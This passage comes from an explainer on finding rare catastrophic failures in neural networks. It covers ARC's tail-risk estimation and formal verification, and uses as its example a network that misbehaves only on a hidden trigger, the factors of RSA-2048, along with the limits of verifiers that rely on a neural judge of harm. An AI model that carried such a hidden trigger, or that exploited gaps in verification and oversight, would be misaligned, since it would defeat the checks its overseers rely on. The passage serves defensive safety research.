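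The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* proposes estimating the probability of a catastrophic input even when nobody can find one. It models the people or programs searching for failures as a random process and estimates the chance that this process produces one. For example, a network might fail only when its input contains the factors of RSA-2048, which nobody knows how to compute, but a process that types random digits has a tiny, nonzero chance of typing them. Sampling would almost certainly show no failures, so a useful estimate would have to come from analysing how the network computes its answers.

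### Proving that no failure exists

*Formal verification* replaces the search for a failing input with a proof that there is none. For an image classifier, it can certify that no permitted change to a given picture, even one an adversary could never have found, will alter the label. In principle, verification could also expose the program that pays out when given the factors of RSA-2048, because mathematicians can prove that a number has factors without finding them. The verifier would still have to identify the check for those factors inside the network.

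Exact verification quickly becomes impractical as networks grow. Many networks consist of units that are either on or off for a given input, and an exact method may have to consider every combination. With 300 units there are $2^{300}$ combinations, or about $2 \times 10^{90}$, although good methods rule out most of them in large groups.

Faster methods let the numbers inside the network vary over ranges that include impossible combinations. If no failure appears in those ranges, the proof is valid for all real inputs. If one does appear, it may be a false alarm, as with the two activations that can never differ. Latent training also searches for failures in a space that includes impossible combinations, but it doesn't prove that none remain.

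Verification also requires an exact definition of failure. "Never pay an account that is missing from the company's records" is precise enough to check, and a proof that the learner follows this rule would hold even for a message containing the factors of RSA-2048. "Never give harmful advice" is too vague. Using a neural network to judge harm would make the definition precise, but the proof would then guarantee only that the learner never gives advice the network judges harmful, and the network could misjudge some advice.
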